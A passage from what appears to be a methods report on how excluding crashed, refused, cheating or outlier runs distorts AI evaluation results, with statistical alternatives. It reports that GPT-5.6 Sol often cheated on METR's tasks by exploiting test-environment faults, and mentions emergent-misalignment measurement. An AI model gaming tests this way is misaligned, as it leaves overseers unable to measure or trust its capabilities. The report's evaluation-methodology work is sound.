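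Retrying crashed runs gives every task a result, but it can bias the measured rate of harm as much as dropping them does. Suppose an agent takes a harmful route in half its attempts, and that route crashes the software half the time. Of every 100 first attempts, 25 finish harmfully, 50 finish safely and 25 crash. The retries that finish have the same 1:2 ratio of harmful to safe results, so the measured rate of harm is a third instead of a half. UK AISI warns of this problem and advises evaluators to check whether retried runs have significantly different results from the others.

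By default, Inspect does not treat a refusal by the model provider's content filter as an error, and it scores whatever the agent produced. Another setting turns such refusals into errors, which can remove them from the results. Inspect also scores runs that reach a limit on time, messages or tokens, "nearly always" as incorrect, according to UK AISI's earlier guide, *Errors and Limits*. An incorrect score counts against the model on a test of skill, but on a test that counts harmful acts, a run that stops before the act would probably count as safe.

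Inspect records how many results it scored and how many it left unscored, but these counts can understate how many results were lost. If an evaluator runs an item twice and gets one correct answer and one unscored result, the default averaging gives the item a score of 1 and reports no unscored items. Errors don't appear in either count, so a reader needs the records of the individual runs to find them.

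### Runs lost to infrastructure

Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks at a computer's command line. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, examined how its trials ended and kept only those that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or a timeout. This removed roughly 27% of trials, including those that ended in authentication errors, interruptions at the model provider, or crashes of the sandbox (the sealed-off computer in which an agent works). If half the remaining trials passed, the pass rate over all trials could be from 36.5% to 63.5%, depending on how the removed ones would have ended.

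That range is a worst case, since many of these failures happen before the agent has done anything. The filter also applies only to the breakdown of how trials ended. But the 27% covers all agents together, so the share could differ widely between agents. Agents may also cause some of the failures themselves, because an agent that uses too much memory can crash its sandbox.

Keeping timed-out trials can change how agents compare. Buchanan and colleagues graded each of these trials on the state in which the agent had left the task, and 11.8% passed. Timeouts made up 68% of failed trials under Claude Code and 18% under Gemini CLI, two of the programs through which models act. Suppose one agent on each program passed half its trials. Dropping the failures that timed out would raise the pass rate to 76% under Claude Code and 55% under Gemini CLI.

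Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, give a much fuller account of lost runs. Their benchmark asks agents to make scientific programs run faster. In version 1.0, eight agents attempted 32 tasks three times each, which gave 768 scored runs. Another 427 runs went unscored:

| Reason | Unscored runs |
|---|---|
| Connection to the model failed after all retries | 215 |
| Infrastructure cancelled the run | 108 |
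| Valid, but older than the three latest runs | 65 |
| Infrastructure error during the run | 18 |
| A continuation replaced the run | 13 |
| Unexplained error | 4 |
| Missing or faulty result from the checking program | 4 |

Excluding the 78 spare and continued runs, 349 of the 1,195 runs (29%) failed for technical or unexplained reasons. This is close to the share in Terminal-Bench, so losses of this size may be normal for long agent tasks.

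Liu and colleagues selected runs without regard to their scores. They used the three latest eligible runs of each agent on each task and replaced any that infrastructure problems had stopped. They counted wrong output, timeouts and running out of memory as the agent's failures. Counting memory failures this way avoids the ambiguity of the sandbox crashes in Terminal-Bench.

A rule that discards runs regardless of their scores can still favour short runs. The agent Hy3 took an average of 254 steps per task, and GLM-5.3-Flash took 774. If every step had a 1-in-5,000 chance of a fatal connection failure, Hy3 would lose about 5% of its runs and GLM-5.3-Flash about 14%. Within each agent, the longest runs would be the most likely to be lost. Restarting a failed run from scratch doesn't correct this, because the new run is also more likely to survive if it is short. The published counts pool all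 eight agents, so they can't be used to check whether this happened.

Continuing an interrupted run avoids that selection but can give the agent extra time, because the continuation keeps the earlier session's history and gets a new eight-hour limit. In an earlier set of 842 runs, 91 were continuations. Their median length was 2.9 hours including the interrupted part, but ten took more than eight hours in total. Kimi K3, which ran once per task, had continuations as its scored runs on 16 of the 32 tasks, while GLM-5.3 had one.

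Under the stricter version 1.1, the evaluators choose each replacement run in advance and use its result whatever it is. They count as failures any runs that a provider's safety system stopped, and they have committed to releasing every run, including the failed and replaced ones.

### Faults in graders and simulated users

Some evaluations use one language model to play the user and others to grade the agent, and any of them can make mistakes. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, tested assistants that send emails and spend money for a user. They work for Wajo, which makes one of the assistants, Fo. They ran six configurations on 294 tasks, three times each, for 882 runs per configuration, and published these counts:

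| Configuration | Unmeasured | Excluded for simulated-user errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fo | 23 | 3 |
| Fo without guardrails | 19 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24 | 2 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 22 | 7 |
| OpenClaw | 8 | 9 |

The researchers also repeated 53 runs of GLM 5.3 Flash, the only model whose service could switch between host companies partway through a run. In most of the unmeasured runs, two grading models disagreed.

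The last column is the most worrying in principle, because its exclusion rule depends on the run's result. The researchers read all 1,910 exchanges with the simulated user and judged 11% of its decisions wrong. They excluded a run only if a wrong decision could have changed the result on a criterion the run had failed, and they kept runs that passed with the help of a wrong decision. This rule can only make an assistant look better. It removed ten runs of Fo without guardrails but only one of GPT-5.6 Sol.

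In this case the bias was small. Olieslagers and colleagues repeated the analysis without these exclusions, and no configuration's success or trust rate changed by more than 0.8 percentage points. When they excluded every run with any simulated-user error, no rate changed by more than 2 percentage points. The ranking stayed the same in both analyses.

The rule for unmeasured runs also depends partly on the result, but it has the opposite effect. The researchers normally excluded a run when graders disagreed, but kept it if they had recorded a violation anyway. This makes every assistant look slightly less trustworthy.

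Readers can also use the counts to test the main result. Each configuration made 180 runs on tasks designed to tempt it into a violation. Fo had 10 violations in 172 measured runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 43 in 174. If all eight of Fo's missing runs were violations and none of Claude's six were, Fo would still have only 18 violations to Claude's 43. The benefit of Fo's guardrails is less certain. Without them, Fo had 20 violations in 173 runs, which was not significantly different from the 10 it had with them, and the same worst case would narrow the gap to 18 against 20.

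Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, had a stronger reason to discard runs. Their method rewrites the simulated user's personality to find behaviour that makes an agent fail. But if the simulated user misstates the task, the agent may fail through no fault of its own, and keeping that run would raise a false alarm about the agent. The researchers audited 872 conversations from an earlier benchmark and found serious errors of this kind in 28%.

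The researchers had two AI judges check every test run, removed the invalid ones, and scored each task as the average of whichever of its three runs remained. To check how much this mattered in one set of airline tasks, they compared the ordinary user with each of four difficult users, keeping only tasks in which all three runs were valid under both users. Three of these comparisons lost no tasks. The fourth lost one task out of 50, which changed the measured drop in the agent's score from 9.0 to 9.5 points.

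The losses were larger in a set of 43 maths problems, where the new personality lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 33.7 points. Xie and colleagues also report the share of problems that the agent solved at least once, at least twice and three times, using only problems with three valid runs. The shares for the ordinary user fit all 43 problems, but those for the new personality are 82.5%, 60.0% and 25.0%, which fit 33, 24 and 10 problems out of 40. Three problems must therefore have lost at least one run each. Every problem kept at least one valid run, so at most six runs are missing. Even if the agent had succeeded in all six, its average would rise by less than 5 points, too little to explain the drop.

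Human reviewers also read 150 failed runs that the judges had accepted and found 148 valid. This shows that the judges accepted few invalid failures. The check can't measure how many valid runs the judges discarded, because the reviewers saw only accepted runs.

### Where the rule uses the score

The clearest case of exclusion by score in machine learning is MLPerf Training, which measures how long a computer system takes to train a model. Training times vary between identical runs, so each entrant trains the model five times for image tasks and ten times for most others. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) sets the rule that the fastest and slowest runs are dropped and the rest averaged. *MLPerf HPC* (2021) describes a version for supercomputers that does the same.

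MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest run, which trims 20% from each end of a set of five runs and 10% from each end of a set of ten. An ordinary t test on the remaining times would find too many false differences, but MLPerf avoids this error because it reports an average without such a test. *Benchmark Suite Results*, from MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, gives rough margins of 2.5% either way for image tasks and 5% for others.

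Version 1.0 of Accelerate Bench first chose runs without regard to score, but then also selected among them by score. From each agent's three runs on a task, it reported the one with the median score, discarding the best and the worst. This changed the order of some closely matched agents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 20.7% over all its runs and GLM-5.2 averaged 17.8%, but their reported scores were 19.1% and 19.9%. Differences this small are within the normal variation between runs, and Liu and colleagues warn against ranking agents on them. Version 1.1 scores a single run per task.

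The median of three runs would be a poor choice for safety tests. If an agent misbehaves in one of the three, the median run shows no misbehavior. An agent with a 10% chance of misbehaving in each run would show a violation in only 2.8% of medians.

None of the safety evaluations above drops runs by a sigma, IQR or MAD rule, and AISI's guides to scoring and errors don't include one. These cases are too few to show that such rules are rare in safety testing, and an evaluator can apply one in a few lines of analysis code without mentioning it. Elsewhere in machine learning, some researchers recommend filtering outliers from perplexity scores.

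### Leaving out incoherent answers

Research on emergent misalignment has its own exclusion rule. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of material makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues introduced the usual way of measuring it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that most published findings rely on a single misalignment rate calculated this way.

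An AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment with human values and on coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that without the coherence condition, a model damaged by training might look malicious when it was only producing nonsense. The paper says the condition also excludes refusals, which may score low on alignment.

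*Position* (2026) leaves incoherent answers out of the denominator when calculating misalignment rates. It trained models on harmless but unusual preferences, then asked each model each of eight questions 150 times, for 1,200 answers per model. After training on unusual tastes in art, 54 of the 918 coherent answers were misaligned (5.9%). After training on toilet humour, 47 of the 1,039 coherent answers were misaligned (4.5%). If each result comes from one model, excluding incoherent answers removed 24% of the first model's answers and 13% of the second's.

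Dividing by all 1,200 answers gives rates of 4.5% and 3.9%. More than half of the gap between the two models therefore comes from how many answers the filter removed. The gap is not statistically significant with either denominator, but the same effect could matter in a larger experiment. Dividing by only the coherent answers measures how often a coherent answer is misaligned, while dividing by all answers measures how often a user would get an answer that is both coherent and misaligned.

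This filter uses the same coherence cut-off of 50 for every model, so it doesn't create false differences between identical models as a sigma rule does. But when training harms one model's coherence more than the other's, the two models' rates are calculated from different selections of answers.

The filter also depends on the judge scoring coherence separately from alignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) instructs a judge to do this, telling it that a completely incorrect answer can still score 100 if it is coherent. Even so, a judge might rate a shocking answer as incoherent, and the filter would then remove the kind of answer the researchers want to count. Publishing the rate both with and without incoherent answers would show how much the filter changes it.

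The rules differ most in whether they use the result and in how much their users publish about the losses:

| Suite or study | What it drops | Does the rule depend on the score? | Separate limits for each model? | Published counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Errors, if the evaluator tolerates them, and runs without a readable grade | No | No | Unscored results in the summary, errors only in the run records |
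| Terminal-Bench, breakdown of outcomes | Infrastructure failures | No | No | Overall share, about 27% |
| Accelerate Bench 1.0, choice of runs | Infrastructure failures and spare runs | No | No | By cause, for eight agents together |
| Accelerate Bench 1.0, reported run | The best and worst of three runs | Yes | Yes, for each agent and task | Fixed by the rule |
| Olieslagers and colleagues, grader disagreements | Runs without a clear result | Partly, since recorded violations stay in | No | For each configuration |
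| Olieslagers and colleagues, simulated-user errors | Runs that an error may have caused to fail | Yes, only failures can go | No | For each configuration |
| Xie and colleagues | Runs in which the simulated user broke the task | No | No | Tasks left in the airline check |
| MLPerf Training | The fastest and slowest runs | Yes | Yes, for each system | Fixed by the rule |
| *Position*, coherence filter | Answers that the judge rates incoherent | On a separate coherence score | No | Number of coherent answers |

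## Measured effects of discarding runs on AI evaluation results

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for risks, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got three very different estimates of the model's time horizon from the same runs. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that it is expected to complete half the time. The time horizon measures ability rather than safety, but METR uses it to judge risks such as an AI system automating AI research.

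GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. It exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. The estimate depends on how METR treats those attempts:

| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
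| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities.

### Why discarding the cheating made the estimate so uncertain

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon. The model makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a human expert needs, and the time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Tasks that the model nearly always solves give little information about this point, so for a model as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol, the informative tasks are the longest ones. METR warns that its task set can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

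A task disappears from the data only if the model cheated in every attempt, which happened with several of the informative long tasks. Without them, the curve depends more on shorter tasks that the model usually solves, and many curves fit those about equally well. A steep curve crosses 50% soon after the longest remaining task, while a shallow one may cross it thousands of hours later, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Its upper end is almost 900 times its lower end, compared with eight times when cheating counts as failure.

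Discarding runs can also distort a task's result when some of its attempts remain. Suppose a model makes six attempts at a ten-hour task, solves it honestly once, fails once and cheats four times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, and 83% if cheating counts as success. The 50% figure is right only if the model would have solved half of the four discarded attempts without cheating. If the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, 50% is too high.

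Counting cheating as failure, by contrast, understates a model's ability when it cheats on tasks it could have solved. This is falsely reassuring when the ability itself is the danger. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An estimate of 71 hours would put it far ahead. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

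The choice mattered less in November 2025, when METR evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An AI monitor checked 385 runs and flagged 27 as possible cheating, and human reviewers confirmed 14. Counting those 14 runs, about 4% of the total, as failures cut the estimated time horizon by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. If METR had dropped every flagged run, it would also have lost the 13 that the reviewers cleared.

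METR also tried leaving out seven tasks that seemed faulty, which raised the estimate by about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. It called this "a highly biased procedure" because it had looked for faults only in failed runs. Both new estimates may have been too high, but the comparison between the model and its predecessor, GPT-5, hardly changed, because leaving out the same tasks raised GPT-5's estimate by about the same percentage.

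### How exclusion by status misleads

Excluding runs by score can mislead by making the standard error too small. When an evaluator excludes runs by status, the ordinary standard error is still correct for the remaining runs, but the comparison is misleading if the discarded runs differ from the kept ones more for one model than for the other.

The size of the bias follows from a short calculation. Suppose an evaluator keeps a share *a* of a model's violating runs and a share *b* of its safe runs. The odds of a violation are the number of violating runs divided by the number of safe runs, so

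measured odds = true odds × a / b.

If a power cut removes violating and safe runs at the same rate, *a* equals *b* and the odds of a violation do not change. If *a*/*b* differs from 1 but is the same for two identical models, both measured violation rates are wrong, but the models still look alike. A false difference appears when *a*/*b* differs between the models.

Suppose two models each commit violations in 20 of 200 runs. All of model A's runs finish, but half of model B's violating runs time out, perhaps because the harmful route takes longer, and the evaluator drops them. That leaves model B with 10 violations in 190 runs, which lowers its measured violation rate from 10% to 5.3%.

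If A has exactly 20 violations in 200 runs and B has 10 in the remaining 190, a t test gives a p-value of 0.08. But the counts vary by chance, and about 42% of such comparisons are significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 runs per model, the share rises to more than 97%. Nearly all of these false positives make B look safer, which is false reassurance if B is the new release and a false alarm if A is.

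Adding runs makes the problem worse because it reduces random error but not the gap between 10% and 5.3%. The effect is much smaller when fewer violating runs are lost. If only one in ten of B's violating runs times out, the false-positive rate is about 6% with 200 runs per model and 11% with 1,000.

In the main example, B loses only 5% of its runs, which few readers would question. The bias can occur even when both models lose the same number of runs. If A also lost ten runs, all of them safe, each model would have 190 left, but A's measured rate would rise to 10.5% and the gap would widen.

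Keeping the timed-out runs does not always solve the problem. If the transcripts already contain the harmful act when time runs out, the evaluator can grade them and recover the true rate of 10%. But if the time limit stops the runs before the act, counting them as safe gives B a rate of 5%, which is slightly further from the true rate than the result of dropping them. An evaluator who can't tell how the runs would have ended can still calculate the lowest and highest possible rates.

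Statisticians classify missing results by what caused the loss, and *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates three cases for AI benchmarks:

- Results are missing completely at random if the loss has nothing to do with the model, the task or the result. Losing them only makes the estimate less precise.
- Results are missing at random, a confusing name, if the loss depends on recorded facts such as the model and the task but not otherwise on the result. Comparing the models task by task can then correct the bias.
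- Results are missing not at random if the loss depends on the result itself, as in the timeout example. The remaining runs can't show how large the bias is.

The framework lists safety refusals as an example of both the first and third cases. The first is hard to defend on a safety benchmark, because a refusal is one of the outcomes the benchmark is meant to measure.

### Refusals in the denominator

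Dropping refusals usually makes a model look less safe. Suppose a model responds to 100 harmful prompts with 60 refusals, 36 harmless answers and 4 harmful ones. Its violation rate is 4%. If the evaluator drops the refusals, 4 of the remaining 40 responses are violations, and the rate rises to 10%.

If a second model also gives 4 harmful answers but refuses none of the other 96 prompts and answers them all harmlessly, its rate stays at 4%. The first model then looks two and a half times as dangerous, although both gave the same number of harmful answers. The difference is not significant with 100 prompts (p = 0.17), but with 1,000 prompts and the same proportions, the p-value is about 0.00001, and the evaluator raises a false alarm about the model that refuses more.

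The 10% figure is the share of the model's actual answers that are harmful, which may be useful to someone who expects attackers to find ways around refusals. Most readers would take a violation rate to mean how often a harmful request gets a harmful answer, which this figure does not estimate.

In tests of dangerous abilities, a refusal can look like a lack of skill. In Inspect, a refused task typically scores zero by default, which UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes as "indistinguishable from a genuine failure". A model could therefore appear unable to carry out a cyberattack when a safety filter had stopped it from trying. Dropping those runs would leave an estimate based only on the tasks the filter let through, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

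A third option is to replace the refusal with another model's answer. When the safety filter for Anthropic's Claude 5 models declines a request, Inspect can send it to another Claude model. The run then has a complete transcript and a normal score, but part of that score comes from the second model. On a safety benchmark, the second model's harmful answer could replace the first model's refusal and count against the first model. Inspect records which model produced each response, so evaluators who check can separate them.

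### What crashed runs would have done

Evaluators usually don't know how a crashed run would have ended, but an experiment described in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* came close to showing this. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting killed the sandbox as soon as it exceeded the task's specified resources, and the loosest had no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest setting to 0.5% under the loosest, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

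Raising the limit to three times the specification cut the error rate from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in the success rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). The comparison could have missed a rise of one or two percentage points, but Anthropic also reports that most of the tasks that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway.

Removing the limit altogether cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points. Even if every run that avoided an error at this stage had succeeded, those runs would explain less than half of the gain. The rest came from agents using methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. The resource limit therefore changed what the benchmark measured as well as how often runs crashed.

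If crashed runs would mostly have failed, dropping them favours whichever model crashes more. Suppose two models each solve half of all their tasks, but one crashes on 5.8% of them and the other on 0.5%. Dropping the crashes raises their success rates to 53.1% and 50.3%, a gap of 2.8 points between equally good models. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard differences under 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

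AI models can crash at different rates even on identical equipment. One Terminal-Bench task requires an agent to fit a statistical model. Under a tight memory limit, some AI models run out of memory while installing the usual Python data-science packages, before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. Discarding runs that ran out of memory would remove failures only from the first group.

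More generous resources can't prevent errors caused by the models' own behaviour. Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its resources using Anthropic's method and gave every task an eight-hour time limit. The remaining errors are mostly refusals and responses that exceed the output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes hit the time and output limits, and used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. If an evaluator discarded every error from this version, most of the discarded errors would be ones the models caused.

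The same error label can also cover different causes. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), language models manage companies in a simulated supply chain. In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to a DeepSeek model failed, as did 8 calls to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The software recorded each failed call as an order of zero and as a rule violation, so keeping the failures made both models appear to break more rules than they did.

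Luna's calls had failed because the researchers exceeded their account's limit on requests per minute, and the failures stopped once they stayed within it. DeepSeek still failed seven times in the second round, each time using its entire allowance of 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning and producing no answer. Luna's failures could reasonably be dropped or repeated, but DeepSeek's were part of how the model behaves. *MANGO Arena* recommends reporting an agent's decisions separately from the number of times it made none.

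In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), all the empty responses in the strictest runs came from one model, Claude Fable 5. It gave no response in 2.2% of runs on one test of human-like bias, 17.5% on another and 19.6% on a third. These missing responses may be related to the model's tendency to hedge, and could make it look more or less biased. The study therefore leaves Fable 5 out of its conclusions on one of the tests.

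Some benchmarks count every crash as a failure. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on biological data, does this and calls the rule conservative because it penalises models that crash. The rule would not be conservative in a test of dangerous biological skills, where a low score makes a model look safer.

### Scores before and after dropping runs

A few studies calculated the same result with and without the lost runs. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) compared two scaffolds that both used OpenAI's GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-agent scaffold produced no patch for 50 of the 500 bugs, while Agentless produced none for 4. Agentless led by 15.6 percentage points when missing patches counted as failures and by 13.3 when they were left out.

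The exclusion helped SWE-agent because it removed more of that scaffold's failures. The 2.3-point effect is modest and does not change which scaffold leads, but an effect of that size could reorder two closely matched agents. Readers can rarely check published scores for this effect. None of the 50 software repositories that Masters and colleagues examined reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the main score.

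Dropping runs can also remove a significant finding. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write their own scaffolds for playing a set of computer games, then revise them twice using the results from five practice games. From the first version to the last, scores improved by 5.62 points more on the practice games than on twenty games not used for revision (95% interval 1.78 to 9.77).

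When Lehmann and Vahdati excluded games affected by recovery from interrupted runs, the difference fell to 4.21 points, with an interval of −0.05 to 8.87. Because the interval now includes zero, the result is no longer significant at the 5% level, although the estimate fell by only about a quarter. The smaller estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, because longer games may be more likely to be interrupted.

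### Faults that leave ordinary scores

A faulty run can finish without crashing and produce a normal-looking number. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recalculated results from two public leaderboards using their published files and found four faults in the software that graded, priced and stored the runs, none of which made it stop with an error.

The most damaging fault affected scores for TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tested nine models with two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark and one for general use. On the 41 tasks that involve the booking database, the general scaffold scored 13 percentage points lower than the other. But TAU-bench grades a conversation only after it has formally ended, and the general scaffold often sent a last message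 and exited without formally ending the conversation. The grader ran on only 51% of the general scaffold's conversations, compared with 98% of the other's, and HAL stored the ungraded ones as failures.

When Liu graded the missing conversations under the benchmark's own rule, the general scaffold's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the two scaffolds tied. Much of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, so the gain is weak evidence of skill, but the other scaffold had already benefited from the same rule. On tasks that require a change, the general scaffold's accuracy still rose from 0.28 to 0.33.

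An outlier rule would not have found this fault. The eighteen published accuracies, one for each model with each scaffold, range from 0.10 to 0.52, and a shared 2-sigma rule would keep everything between 0.05 and 0.59. A rule applied to single conversations would not have found it either, because a zero for an ungraded conversation is identical to a zero for a genuine failure.

Dropping the ungraded conversations would have introduced a different error. If the grader also ran on about 51% of the general scaffold's attempts at these 41 tasks, the scaffold's accuracy on the graded attempts was about 0.59, well above the corrected 0.43. Counting only those attempts would have put the general scaffold roughly 15 points ahead. On the same assumption, only about 27% of the ungraded conversations were successes. How a conversation ended was related to how well it had gone, so the graded half did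 not represent the rest.

The other three faults also produced believable results. HAL counted some model calls twice, which doubled the reported cost in 70 of 134 runs. One run that cost $74.99 was reported as $149.98, and both figures are plausible. In 68% of 2,334 airline records, the grader's own reference actions were listed among the agent's actions. In 58 of those records, the agent had used no tools. A safety researcher searching such records for forbidden actions could blame an agent for something the grader did.

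The fourth fault occurred on τ²-bench, a newer version of the same benchmark, when Liu regraded old conversations with its updated software. The software misread the type of test in four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 percentage points. Anyone who saw a score fall from 0.99 to 0.17 would be suspicious, but 0.17 alone is an ordinary score for a weak agent.

HAL's maintainers confirmed the three faults on their leaderboard and added warnings, but by early November 2026 they had not changed the published results. All four cases involve tests of skill. A safety benchmark that grades only completed conversations could have the same fault with the opposite effect, because a zero recorded for an ungraded conversation would mean the agent had done no harm.

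### No count of false positives for exclusion by score

All of these measurements concern exclusion by status, changes to the equipment or faults in grading. No published experiment appears to have applied a score-based rule, such as a sigma or IQR rule, to repeated runs of a safety benchmark and counted how often it created false differences. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) used the IQR rule to remove prompts of unusual length from five safety benchmarks before grouping the rest by subject, but it did not filter models' scores.

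Repeated null tests on stored runs of one model could provide that count, but they need many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues collected ten runs per configuration on SWE-Bench-Verified, which would give two groups of five. A 2-sigma rule with a separate cut-off for each group can't drop any runs from groups that small.

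## Ways to compare models that keep the false-positive rate correct

An evaluator who keeps every run and uses an ordinary t test gets false positives at roughly the nominal rate, but a few extreme runs can hide a real difference between the models. Other tests limit the influence of those runs and still keep the false-positive rate near 5%. They don't all compare the same thing, so the evaluator should choose a test before looking at the scores.

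### The Yuen–Welch test

The Yuen–Welch test compares trimmed means. Unlike an ordinary t test on the remaining runs, it calculates the standard error from the Winsorized variance to account for the trimming.

Suppose a model has *n* runs and the evaluator trims *g* of them from each end, leaving h = n − 2g. Let *W* be the sum of the squared deviations of the Winsorized scores from their own average. For each model, calculate

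d = W / (h(h − 1))

and then, for the comparison,

t = (trimmed mean of A − trimmed mean of B) / √(d_A + d_B)

degrees of freedom = (d_A + d_B)² / (d_A²/(h_A − 1) + d_B²/(h_B − 1)).

The degrees of freedom determine how large t must be for significance. Each model has its own *d*, so the test does not require the models to have equal spread.

Trimming 20% from each end is a common choice. For model A in the ten-run example, that removes 52, 70, 83 and 86, and the other six scores average 77.3. The Winsorized list is 73, 73, 73, 75, 77, 78, 79, 82, 82, 82, so *W* is 130.4 and *d* is 130.4 / (6 × 5), or 4.35. Each of model B's scores is six points lower, so its *d* is the same and t is 6 / √8.69, or 2.03, with 10 degrees of freedom.

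| Analysis of the same twenty scores | Standard error of the gap | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| t test on all runs | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.18 |
| t test on the runs left after trimming | 1.8 | 3.3 | 0.008 |
| Yuen–Welch test | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.07 |

The second and third rows use the same surviving runs and the same six-point gap. Only the standard error differs.

Bakker and Wicherts recommend using the Yuen–Welch test or a rank test without removing outliers first. In their simulations, both tests kept the false-positive rate at the nominal level. They lost very little power when the data had no outliers and had good power when there were outliers.

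The large-sample formulas give a similar estimate of how trimming affects power. For normal scores, trimming 20% from each end gives an average with 14% higher variance than the plain average, so an evaluator needs about 14% more runs for the same power. For Laplace scores, which have heavier tails, the same trimming gives an average with 35% lower variance than the plain average.

The drawback is that a trimmed mean describes only a model's middle runs. In the earlier example of two models with equal average harm, the steady model has a trimmed mean of 20 and the erratic one 14.5, and the difference is significant under the Yuen–Welch test (p = 0.03). The erratic model's middle runs are less harmful, but this doesn't show that the model is safer, because the result doesn't reflect its two runs that scored 44. For pass/fail results, the test is useless when violations are rare, because the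 trimming removes them all.

### Rank tests

A rank test uses only the order of the scores. The best-known one, the Mann–Whitney test, compares each of A's runs with each of the other model's runs and counts how often A's run scores higher, with ties counting as half. In the ten-run example, A's run scores higher in 75 of the 100 pairs, compared with an expected 50 if the models were identical. The p-value is about 0.06. Changing A's lowest score from 52 to 47 would not affect the result, so an evaluator has little reason to remove that score.

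A rank test compares the order of the scores, not their averages. If each of the steady model's runs is paired with each of the erratic model's, the steady model has the higher harm score in 65.5% of pairs, although both models average 20. That difference isn't significant with ten runs each, but it would be with forty runs each in the same proportions, and the erratic model would look better. A run that scored 44 counts no more than one that scored 31, since both exceed every score from the steady model. Ranks therefore discard relevant information when the size of the worst outcome matters.

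Using a rank test after excluding runs doesn't correct the false-positive rate either. If each model has its own 2-sigma cut-off, the limits still shift with chance error in that model's average. For large normal samples, the calculated false-positive rate on the remaining runs is 9.3% for a Mann–Whitney test, compared with 10.9% for a t test.

### Repeating the exclusion in a permutation test

Some evaluators will want to keep their exclusion rule, perhaps because they expect faulty runs. A permutation test lets them do so if it treats the exclusion as part of the analysis:

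1. Apply the exclusion rule to the real data and record the gap between the models.
2. Put all the original runs back together, including the excluded ones, and shuffle the model labels.
3. Apply the rule again from the beginning to the two shuffled groups, and record the new gap.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Count the shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

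If the two models have identical distributions and the runs are independent, the real labels are one of many equally likely arrangements. The gap they produce therefore has at most a 5% chance of falling among the largest 5%. This holds for any number of runs, any shape of distribution and any discard rule that a computer can repeat. It also holds if an evaluator tries three cut-offs and keeps the most favourable one, provided that the program repeats the whole search in every shuffle.

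In the pass/fail example with 19 and 20 violations in 200 runs, the 3-sigma rule deleted only model A's violations, and the t test then gave a p-value of about 0.00001. Shuffling the labels of only the surviving runs gives an even more misleading p-value, about 0.000002, because the deletion is not repeated after each shuffle.

Shuffling all 400 runs gives a very different answer, a p-value of 1. There are 39 violations in total, so in every shuffle one group gets 19 or fewer and loses them all, while the other gets at least 20 and keeps them. The gap is therefore always at least 10 percentage points, and the real gap is exactly 10.

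The guarantee applies only when the models' distributions are identical. If the models have the same average but one is less consistent, a shared cut-off still creates the false gap that Karch objects to, and that gap can be significant in the permutation test. The significant result correctly indicates that the models differ in some way, but the evaluator may wrongly conclude that one is safer on average.

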